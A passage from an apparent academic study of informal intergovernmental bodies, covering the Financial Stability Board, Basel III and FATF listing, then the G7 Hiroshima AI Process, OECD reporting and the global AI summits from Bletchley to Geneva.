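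Støre's complaint concerns the G20's effects on nonmembers as well as their status. Viola points out that the G20 can affect these states by working through organizations that include them, without admitting them to its own discussions. The SDRs did outsiders no harm, since every IMF member received a share. Exclusion from the discussions matters much more when the G20 agrees on rules that other states must follow or on penalties for those that do not.

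Outsiders have since gained some access. The African Union is now a G20 member, and the Global Governance Group had grown to 30 countries by 2024, according to its *Letter dated 5 July 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Singapore*. Støre himself went to a G20 summit as prime minister. He says in the Norwegian government's *Prime Minister Støre to participate in G20 Summit* that Norway used two years as a guest country to promote its trade and economic interests. But guest countries attend by invitation and have no right to return.

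### The Financial Stability Board

At the London summit in 2009, the G20 leaders also turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a broader mandate and more members. The G7 had set up the Forum in 1999 to bring together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international institutions. Helleiner (2010) describes the FSB as the G20 leaders' first major institutional innovation.

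The Financial Stability Board makes its decisions in a plenary of central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies, deputy finance ministers and representatives of bodies such as the IMF and the Basel Committee. A country's number of seats depends on the size of its economy and financial markets. A full-time secretary general runs the secretariat in Basel (Financial Stability Board, 2009). The Board still has no treaty, although the G20 agreed in 2011 to give it legal personality.

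Members of the FSB commit to implementing international financial standards, including 12 key ones, and to undergoing periodic peer reviews. The reviewers can draw on assessments by IMF and World Bank staff, so they do not have to rely only on a government's reports about itself. The FSB's staff support this work but cannot compel a member to act on the findings.

Countries outside the FSB had made no such commitments, and Helleiner lists the FSB's legitimacy with these countries among its main challenges. The G7 had first hoped to reach them by making compliance with the standards a condition of IMF loans. Hagebölling recounts that developing countries opposed this and insisted that assessments remain voluntary. The IMF later made financial stability assessments mandatory for 25 members with large or closely connected financial sectors, and then for 29. But the IMF and the World Bank told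 the FSB that their own rules prevented them from taking part in decisions to list uncooperative countries.

The FSB therefore made those decisions itself, using the IMF's and World Bank's findings. It has examined whether more than 60 jurisdictions, most of them not FSB members, cooperate and exchange information with foreign regulators. It found that more than a dozen fell short and worked with them to improve. The possible responses range from confidential talks to restrictions on financial transactions. This arrangement protected the IMF's relations with its members, but it meant that non-members of the FSB were judged by a body they could not join.

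### One Basel standard, from text to bank

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and banking supervisors, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees it. Researchers have classed it both as an informal organization and as a transgovernmental network, but it is not a pure IIGO because it has a permanent secretariat.

The net stable funding ratio shows how a Basel standard works. It is part of Basel III, the set of standards that the Committee wrote after the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, many banks made long-term loans with money that their lenders could withdraw overnight. When those lenders took fright, the banks ran out of cash. The standard requires

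available stable funding ÷ required stable funding ≥ 100 per cent.

Each source of funding counts towards the top of the fraction according to how likely it is to stay with the bank. Shareholders' capital counts in full, the most stable household deposits at 95 per cent, and overnight loans from other banks at zero. Each asset adds to the bottom according to how hard it would be to sell. Most long-term business loans require stable funding worth 85 per cent of their value.

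Suppose a bank has made £100 million of such loans. It has £10 million of capital, £70 million of stable household deposits and £20 million of overnight loans from other banks. All of the capital, 95 per cent of the deposits and none of the overnight loans count as stable funding, which gives it £76.5 million. It needs £85 million, so its ratio is 90 per cent, below the required 100 per cent. If it replaces half of the overnight loans with multi-year bonds, which count in full, the ratio rises to about 102 per cent.

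The Basel Committee's standards do not bind banks until national authorities turn them into rules, which domestic regulators can then enforce like any other banking law. This step is easier than for most international agreements, because many of the officials who negotiate in Basel also write or enforce the rules at home. In the European Union, however, supervisors cannot adopt the standards alone, because elected legislators have to approve much of the banking law.

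Assessors from the Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme then compare the national rule with the text and publish a grade. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the United Kingdom received "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, for its version of the net stable funding ratio. The grade covers only the text of the British rule. Whether a particular British bank has enough stable funding remains a matter for its supervisor.

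The Basel Committee has been unusually persistent in reviewing its members' rules. It reviewed those on capital between 2012 and 2016, short-term liquidity between 2014 and 2017, and stable funding between 2018 and 2025. Further reviews are under way, on a timetable that runs to 2030. Rotating chairs would struggle to maintain such a long programme, or to use the same method to compare countries assessed seven years apart. A permanent staff makes this much easier, but has no authority to change a member's rules.

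### How far members have adopted Basel III

Members have adopted most of Basel III, but late. The Basel Committee published the last parts between 2017 and 2019 and set 1 January 2023 as the starting date, with a five-year phase-in for some elements. According to the Committee, three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published all the required rules by the end of September 2026, but fewer had put them into effect.

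| Part of the final Basel III standards | Share of members where it was in effect, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the limit on how far banks' own models can reduce capital | About 85% |
| Losses on derivatives when a trading partner's credit weakens | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, meaning losses on trading | More than 40% |
| All of the final standards | 47% |

The main obstacle is the market risk standard, which only one more jurisdiction brought into effect during the year. In its update for the previous year, the Basel Committee (2025) put implementation of the credit and operational risk rules at about 80 per cent, so little of that work remained. With few exceptions, members have announced that banks must apply the remaining standards by April 2027, more than four years after the agreed date.

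In March 2026 the governors and heads of supervision announced that about 75 per cent of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026). That figure includes jurisdictions that had not yet implemented the standards, so it makes progress look faster than the 47 per cent figure does.

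Some large members have departed from the revised standards or fallen behind in adopting them. In September 2025, seven jurisdictions had not drafted rules for at least one of the standards. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that Turkey and India had none of them fully in effect. This kind of monitoring works only while members keep supplying information. The Committee leaves Russia out of the totals because Russia has not updated its information since September 2021.

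The United States presents a different problem because other countries watch what it does. On 19 March 2026, its regulators proposed a substantial revision of their capital rules with adjustments specific to the US, according to *Basel III*, a comparison of the American, British and European approaches by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. Critics considered parts of the existing American rules stricter than the final Basel standards required. The standards set only a minimum, so relaxing those parts would breach them only if a rule fell below that minimum. If that happened, banks elsewhere could ask their own governments for the same treatment.

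Peer review will come too late to prevent governments from departing from the Basel standards. The Committee does not expect to publish its assessment of the revised American rules on risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs, until the second quarter of 2029. Its assessments of the European Union and Switzerland are due at the same time. By then, banks will have adjusted to whatever rules each government has adopted, and a poor grade will carry no fine. A regulator that wants to follow the standards can cite the grade in domestic debates, but a government determined to depart from them can accept the criticism and keep its own rules.

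### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money. A country with strict rules gains little from them if criminals can move their money through a country with weak ones. The United Nations agreed on a definition of money laundering in a 1988 drugs convention, but only after very slow negotiations. At their 1989 Paris summit, the G7 leaders created the FATF with eight like-minded countries and the European Commission.

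The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a temporary group with a one-year mandate. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations for national law and policy, and the G7 kept it going. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the G7 later also used for its work on AI, has hosted the FATF's secretariat since the early 1990s. Members gave the FATF an open-ended mandate only in 2019. It had 39 members in 2021, but nine regional bodies modelled on it extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions.

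Teams from the FATF, the regional bodies, the IMF or the World Bank assess how each country applies the recommendations, a process called mutual evaluation. They check whether the country has the required laws and whether those laws produce results. A country can meet the legal requirements and still do badly on results, for example if it has made money laundering a crime but never prosecutes anyone.

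Staff matter a great deal to the FATF's work. Its guidance for assessors runs to hundreds of pages, and its secretariat supports the members and regional bodies that use it. Shared methods let the FATF use another organization's evaluation as its own. The IMF aims to carry out about six evaluations a year. IMF and World Bank staff also help countries draft laws and set up agencies to track suspicious transactions. Over about a decade, the World Bank supported more than 100 countries with national risk assessments and trained more than 5,000 people. Without this help, many poorer countries would have found the FATF's recommendations very hard to follow, however much pressure they faced.

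The FATF's members decide whether to penalize a country. Three times a year, the FATF publishes a list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and a list of high-risk countries, known as the black list. For countries on the black list, it calls for closer checks on transactions and, where it considers them necessary, for countermeasures by its members. To get off a list, a country has to carry out an action plan and let a FATF team visit to confirm that the reforms are real and likely to last.

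### Why banks make the lists matter

Listing by the Financial Action Task Force carries no sanction under international law. It has force largely because banks must answer to regulators in their own countries for the customers they accept. When a country is listed, a bank that does business there may have to find out more about its customers and where their money came from. These checks cost money, and the bank's home regulators can penalize it for failing to do them properly.

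A hypothetical bank earns $200,000 a year from handling payments for a small island and $20 million from a large economy. The FATF lists both, and closer checks would cost the bank $500,000 a year on the island and $5 million in the large economy. The bank would lose money on the island, so it leaves, but it stays in the large economy because it still makes a good profit there. Nobody ordered it to leave the island, and it may never have found a suspicious payment from there. If other banks make the same calculation, businesses on the island will struggle to pay for imports or receive money from abroad.

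The threat can therefore be strong even if few banks leave, and governments have a reason to reform quickly. It also follows that listing puts more pressure on a small economy than on a large one with the same failings, regardless of how much dirty money either handles.

Hagebölling reports that the FATF had identified 80 jurisdictions as falling short by February 2020, and that about 60 of them went on to make the minimum reforms. He cites an earlier study which concluded that the economic effects of blacklisting had helped induce both members and non-members to comply. His own research compares the rules on money laundering with those on financial stability, tracing which institution set the standards, which assessed countries and which imposed penalties. He uses this comparison to test explanations for why the G7 and G20 divided the work between clubs and universal organizations.

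That design explains the division of labour well, but it cannot measure the effect of listing. The FATF removes a country from its list only after the country reforms, so a high rate of reform among removed countries partly results from this rule. Many listed countries also received technical help from the IMF and the World Bank, and some would have changed their laws anyway. A better test would compare listed countries with similar ones that narrowly avoided being listed over the same years. Even then, a new law is evidence only of compliance with the recommendations, since criminals may move their money another way.

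The FATF can also suspend its own members. In 2012 it threatened to suspend Turkey unless the country passed an adequate law against terrorist financing. Such a threat works only if the government values its membership and the other members would carry it out.

### Who bears the cost

The FATF began listing countries in 2000 with the G7's explicit backing. Most of the criticism came from countries that had no vote on the standards. The deputy chair of the Caribbean regional body objected that a handful of powerful states should not "usurp the right to dictate standards to the rest of the world". The FATF acknowledged in 2001 that its actions had strained relations with the regional bodies.

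The IMF and the World Bank shared some of these concerns. Their executive boards agreed to use the FATF's recommendations in their assessments on condition that the FATF pause new rounds of listing for at least a year. IMF directors feared that taking part in penalties would damage the Fund's cooperation with its members. The FATF resumed listing under a new procedure in 2007, reportedly at the request of the G20. Countries outside the FATF were now assessed by organizations they belonged to, but they still had no say in what happened to a country that failed.

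Stricter rules also benefit some countries more than others. The countries where criminals bring most of their money, usually large and rich ones, gain the most. For many others, the cost of new agencies and closer supervision exceeds any benefit they see. Some small economies that had built their financial sectors on secrecy or light regulation stood to lose an important source of income.

The FATF was justified in applying its standards even to unwilling countries, because money launderers would have moved to any country it exempted. But this does not justify excluding those countries from its decisions, and representatives of the regional bodies still have no vote in the FATF. In 2010, the G20's critics asked to be consulted before it made decisions that affected them. The case for consultation is much stronger with the FATF, since a listed country can lose business even if its government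 never accepted the standards.

### When pressure works without a treaty

Countries responded most strongly to market pressure when banks had their own reasons to act on a public judgment. When FATF lists a country, the costs of banks that do business there can rise immediately, while a slightly low grade from the Basel Committee gives banks little reason to leave. The effect of listing also depends on whether banks and regulators trust the assessments behind it, and whether the listed country needs access to foreign banks. Large economies are harder to pressure this way because banks earn too much from them to leave.

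Peer review works better with governments that already want to comply. It helps them find mistakes and gives their regulators evidence to use against domestic opponents. Basel members have published most of the agreed rules even though no court can compel them to, but the officials' own power over banking rules probably explains this as much as the reviews do. The delays over market risk and the American proposals show that powerful members may postpone or depart from a standard when it becomes costly for them. Reviewers can report the departure, but they cannot add a market penalty.

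Membership in a club can persuade a government to accept obligations before anyone checks its compliance, as FSB members did when they agreed to peer reviews. It has less effect on countries with no prospect of joining. With those countries, the FATF and the FSB relied on the threat of public naming and on technical help from organizations that included them.

All of these methods also relied on law outside the informal agreements. The G20 used the IMF's treaty and its own members' votes there, countries wrote the Basel standards into their banking rules, and the FATF's lists mattered because regulators could punish a bank for careless checks. A body without a treaty can do a great deal if institutions like these already exist and its members control them, but its declarations would have far less effect in a field where nobody has yet built them.

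## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 work programme on generative AI, at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They had much less to build on than the G20 had in finance, since no treaty organization supervised AI developers and no G7 country yet had a general AI law in force. The process has produced a code of conduct for developers and a system of public reports on how they follow it.

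### How the G7 works

A different country holds the G7 presidency each year. It hosts the summit, chairs the meetings and has the most influence over the agenda. The European Union takes part but never holds the presidency. Each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates with the other sherpas in the months before the summit. Ministers for finance, foreign affairs, digital policy and other subjects hold their own meetings, and working groups of officials prepare the texts. Leaders and ministers publish the results as communiqués or declarations.

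### From the summit to the code of conduct

In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group and discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The instruction appears in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Ministers were to cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brought together governments and outside experts. On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers met online and endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7, 2023).

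On 30 October, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code (G7, 2023). The work had taken a little over five months. In December, ministers combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and joint research projects into what they called a comprehensive policy framework.

### What the code asks of developers

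The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have almost the same eleven headings. The code adds detail about how to carry out the principles.

Under the code, developers should test their systems before release, partly with outside testers, and reduce the risks they find. They should protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and take care over the quality of training data. After release, they should watch for misuse, share information about incidents, and publish reports on what each important new system can and cannot do. They should also disclose their risk management policies and, where they can, help users identify AI-generated content. The remaining actions concern safety research, technical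 standards and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

The code's list of risks was fairly far-sighted for 2023. It includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The code is "voluntary guidance" that uses "should" for almost every action and qualifies many of them further with phrases such as "where appropriate" or "where technically feasible". Governments also keep their discretion, since different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches". The G7 presents the code as something for developers to follow while governments work on more lasting rules. The G7's own main promise is to develop proposals for monitoring.

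The code is also much less precise than the Missile Technology Control Regime's export list. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice some help in making a biological weapon. The code says developers should not deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety", but it does not define "substantial" or specify what test result should stop a release, so the developer can release the model and still maintain that it followed the code. In the G7's defence, experts in 2023 had no agreed way to measure such risks, and the leaders promised to review the text as the technology changed.

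### Borrowing the OECD's staff

The G7 had no staff to collect reports from companies, but the OECD, which has a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat in Paris, did. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD. In 2019 it had adopted its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. These non-binding principles call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. The Hiroshima code builds on them, and the OECD updated them in 2024 to cover generative AI.

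The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes how the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD in 2024 to develop a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework in February 2025. The G7's use of the OECD is a form of orchestration, similar to the G20's use of the IMF.

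The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, which cover the code's eleven actions. A company might have to explain how it identifies risks, who is responsible for handling incidents, and how it tells users that content comes from AI. The OECD publishes the answers in full and expects an update every year.

Nobody systematically checks whether companies' answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". Listing a company as a participant does not mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies its compliance. The OECD may remove a company that gave false information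 or acted contrary to its own report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

The lack of checks is due more to what governments asked for than to a shortage of staff. The Financial Action Task Force, which the OECD also hosts, does check results, but its model would be hard to apply to AI because it assesses governments, and AI developers are mostly private companies. A body with delegated authority could demand a developer's test records and compare them with the developer's report, but companies would have to cooperate only if national law or a treaty required it.

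### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. They included reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

In May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with a simpler version, which combines tick-box answers with written explanations and lets companies focus on the questions that fit their role. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had pledged to use it. The OECD had received 31 reports by the end of September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. It has extended the deadline for reports to be included in its next full analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

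The list of pledges includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not on it, although they could still report without pledging. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much of the most advanced development they cover.

Organizations also seem more likely to take part when their own country is the host. Of the first 24, nine were from Japan, which started the process, and seven were from the United States. None was from Britain, France or Italy. Many French companies made pledges around the 2026 launch in Paris. Governments evidently find it easiest to recruit organizations from their own country, and holding the G7 presidency gives them a reason to try.

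### What the reports contain

The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and potential users.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on models. A customer comparing two developers might therefore find that one report describes an ethics committee and the other describes the developer's latest system.

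Most answers to the questionnaire were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and many did not separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions covered whether an organization did something but not how. Some of the leading model developers, which had the most capacity to give details, instead linked to documents they had already published. Those documents may contain more detail than questionnaire answers would, but companies can change or delete them.

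Bogen and colleagues still see value in reporting because preparing a report can help a company find gaps in its own procedures, and business customers can use the report to ask better questions. The researchers recommend clearer questions, more numbers and disclosure of which parts an independent auditor has checked.

The study has better evidence about what the reports say than about whether the reports change anything. Its 110 survey responses came through professional networks and mailing lists, so they do not represent the whole field. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but not its details. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon by the time the study appeared. The study is still fairly critical of large developers' answers.

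Researchers at the University of Tokyo had earlier interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organizations. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, companies wrote for five audiences, including international bodies and policymakers, which helps explain why the reports were hard to compare. The interviews also revealed objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. A ranking would make the reports more useful to outsiders, but companies that expected to do badly could stop submitting them.

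The newer questionnaire produces somewhat more usable information. It includes questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), which the 2023 code does not mention. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 reporting organizations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those describe specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. These figures are self-reported, but they show governments and customers which practices are uncommon.

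### The supporting countries and the Global Partnership on AI

Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union as members, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬 [Akinai], 2026). A separate Partners' Community of companies and international organizations had 52 members by October.

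Members of the Friends Group endorse the spirit of the process, but the G7 wrote the code and commissioned the monitoring. Reporting is open only to organizations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues listed 13 Friends Group countries whose organizations this rule excluded, among them Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three others on the list, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, were uncertain cases because the EU had adopted the recommendation on its members' behalf. Opening the framework to every Friends Group country would require very little of the G7 and would give these governments a practical reason to belong.

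Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020 with 15 members and combined government meetings with expert working groups. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. The combined programme keeps the partnership's name, and its work includes improving the Hiroshima reporting framework. The merger gave the partnership the support of a treaty organization's permanent staff without requiring its members to negotiate a new treaty.

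### What later presidencies did with it

| Year | Presidency | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Japan | Guiding principles and code of conduct |
| 2024 | Italy | Request to the OECD for monitoring; pilot questionnaire |
| 2025 | Canada | First company reports; new emphasis on AI adoption |
| 2026 | France | Revised questionnaire; new attention to the security of advanced models |

Canada continued the reporting but gave priority to economic growth. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. In December, the G7's *Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) set out a plan to help small businesses adopt AI.

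France restored some of the attention to risk. In their declaration of 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026), the G7 digital ministers commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the expansion of the Friends Group. They also planned talks on making countries' methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

The leaders' attention had moved elsewhere by the time they met in Evian in June. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend two of its most advanced models, and that the company shut them down worldwide. Euronews (2026) describes the order as blocking access by foreign nationals. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working session, and the governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted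 partners" access to advanced American models.

In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They asked a group of financial cybersecurity experts to improve information sharing. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima process.

Some governments then sought a stronger arrangement. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about creating an international organization for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When the digital ministers met online on 20 October, they discussed misuse and loss of control over advanced models. Akinai reports that the French chair's statement listed a new high-level group as one option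 for coordinating the G7's work, which is now split among four groups of officials responsible for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy. The ministers did not decide to create the high-level group, and the chair proposed building on existing work, including the Hiroshima reports.

France and Canada made more specific commitments outside the G7 than those in the 2023 code. On 9 November, they joined Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, ten AI companies and several civil society groups in signing the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format. They cite the Hiroshima process and the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit as groundwork. No other G7 country was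 among the first signatories.

Governments have maintained the Hiroshima commitments and improved the reporting, but they have not made the code of conduct more demanding. Most newer work on advanced models has taken place alongside the code.

### Speed, flexibility and what they cost

The G7 benefited from acting quickly in 2023. Seven governments and the EU agreed on a text within months, while the technology was still new to most of them, and the text's informal status saved them the time needed for ratification. Monitoring was much slower. The first company reports appeared about two years after the Hiroshima summit, because even an informal agreement required the governments to agree on a method and find someone to run it.

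They also gained flexibility. The OECD revised the questionnaire 15 months after its launch and added questions on agents without renegotiating the code. A treaty could allow similar changes if it authorized a technical body to make them, so this advantage comes partly from the OECD's staff.

Members gave up very little sovereignty. The EU later adopted a binding AI law while its partners chose lighter rules, and none of them had to leave the process. But the same freedom left the other members without protection in June 2026. The Hiroshima texts contain no promise about access to models or consulting partners before restricting it, so the American order broke no commitment made there.

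John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, views the G7's record more favourably. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), he reports that members' compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments from the 2025 summit averaged 91 per cent, with the United States at 84 per cent. He argues that common rules benefit companies, which would otherwise face eight different sets. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, a software company that has submitted a report, similarly presents the framework as a way to reduce the number of conflicting requirements.

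The compliance scores show that the G7 governments usually keep their promises on AI, but not that those promises were demanding. A government can easily comply with a promise to share good practice or support small businesses. The scores also don't measure the conduct of developers, on whom the Hiroshima code mainly depends. The argument about common rules is stronger, but the reports can replace other paperwork only if regulators accept them, and regulators have little reason to accept unverified answers.

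Exclusion is a more serious problem for AI than it was for early financial cooperation. Bitter points out that the G7 has become a leading forum for governments and the largest AI companies while leaving out China. Chinese developers make some of the most capable openly available models, but none was among the first 24 reporting organizations. China's absence helped the G7 agree on its code quickly, but it also means the code cannot settle how American and Chinese developers should jointly restrain themselves.

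The process also depends heavily on who holds the presidency. Japan has kept working on the Friends Group since 2023, and the OECD's staff can continue to collect reports whatever the summit discusses, but neither can make the leaders return to the subject. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, and the proposal for a high-level group is still undecided.

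## The AI summits from Bletchley onward

The G7 wrote its AI code of conduct without China. Two days after the G7 leaders published it, the British government opened a wider meeting at Bletchley Park and invited China and the United States. Governments have held three more global AI summits since then, and Switzerland will host the next one in June 2027. The series has no treaty and no permanent secretariat.

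| Summit | Host | Who signed the main texts | United States and China | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | The United States signed both texts, China neither | One of three aims |
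| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries and organizations | China signed, the United States refused | One topic among many |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 86 countries and two organizations at first | Both signed | One of seven pillars |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet held | Not yet held | One of two priorities |

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

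The British government's AI Safety Summit concentrated on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the models' opportunities and risks. The signatories warned that the models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or failure. They promised to study the risks together, but each country kept control of its own policy.

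China signed the declaration but took no part in the most practical agreement, which was about testing new models for dangers. A smaller group of governments and companies discussed this testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten American, British or French companies.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union issued a declaration that listed innovation and inclusion as aims alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without further safeguards. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Most of the practical results still concerned safety, including company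 promises and a plan for a network of government AI safety institutes.

### Paris and New Delhi

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened the agenda to jobs, energy use and wider access to the technology. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

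India's AI Impact Summit was much larger. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries, and describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including "secure & trusted AI", economic growth, science and access to AI resources (ThePrint, 2026). Investment drew more attention than governance, and Fortune (2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion.

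The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), but it mentioned several voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity. Both the United States and China endorsed it. According to Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, the number of endorsements later rose from 88 to 91, and the declaration emphasized respect for national sovereignty. The lack of commitments made the declaration easy to sign, which probably explains the American endorsement better than any change of mind about international rules.

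### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss government will hold its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the priorities are to use AI for innovation and social progress and to develop it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will lead the preparations. The government expects to spend about six million francs and says that sponsors must have no influence.

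These plans give safety a larger place than it had in New Delhi, but the Swiss understand the term more broadly than the British did in 2023. In a July 2026 speech on behalf of about 40 countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted developing countries to take part fully. The programme has less on the risk of losing control of advanced models than Bletchley's did.

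### Is the series an organization?

The summits clearly satisfy the requirement for meetings. Governments have met four times in a little over two years and expect to meet again. Each host organizes its summit with temporary staff.

The summits fit the definition of an IIGO less well on shared expectations. Governments have published a declaration each time without a treaty, as the definition requires. But an IIGO also needs a common purpose, and the hosts have changed the summits' purpose from managing the dangers of frontier models to spreading AI's benefits. A government that signed the declarations at both Bletchley Park and New Delhi has endorsed two largely different programmes.

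The main difficulty is that the summits have no fixed membership. The leaders and ministers who attend have enough authority, but the host decides whom to invite, and no government has a right to return. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributes the declaration to the "countries attending". When the United States refused to sign in Paris, it was not breaking with a group it belonged to, and it signed the next declaration a year later without having to settle anything first.

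There is also a reasonable case for counting the summits as an informal intergovernmental organization. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes them as having moved from ad hoc gatherings to a structured, recurring process, and mentions recommendations to institutionalize them further. The G7 also began as a single summit. Vabulas and Snidal's later reason for excluding conference series, that they have a specific aim and a limited life, fits these summits poorly because nobody has set a date or goal that would end them.

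Their earlier reason, that participants are guests and not members, fits much better. On present evidence, the summits are a conference series with some features of an organization. The closest thing to a membership was the group of ten countries and the European Union that signed both the testing statement in 2023 and the leaders' declaration in Seoul. That group might have become an IIGO if it had kept meeting under its own name, but it split in Paris, where two of its members refused to sign a statement that others signed. The summits would qualify as an IIGO if they had a fixed list of participants with a right to attend and a purpose that the next host could not rewrite alone.

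### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to support a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. They asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, to chair it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit and the first full edition just before Paris. A second edition followed in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

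*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the UK's AI institute published the 2025 edition of the report with contributions from 33 countries. The institute also supplied the secretariat, so the report relies on another organization's staff, much as the Hiroshima process relies on the OECD's. Governments and international organizations nominated an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. The report summarizes evidence and does not recommend policies.

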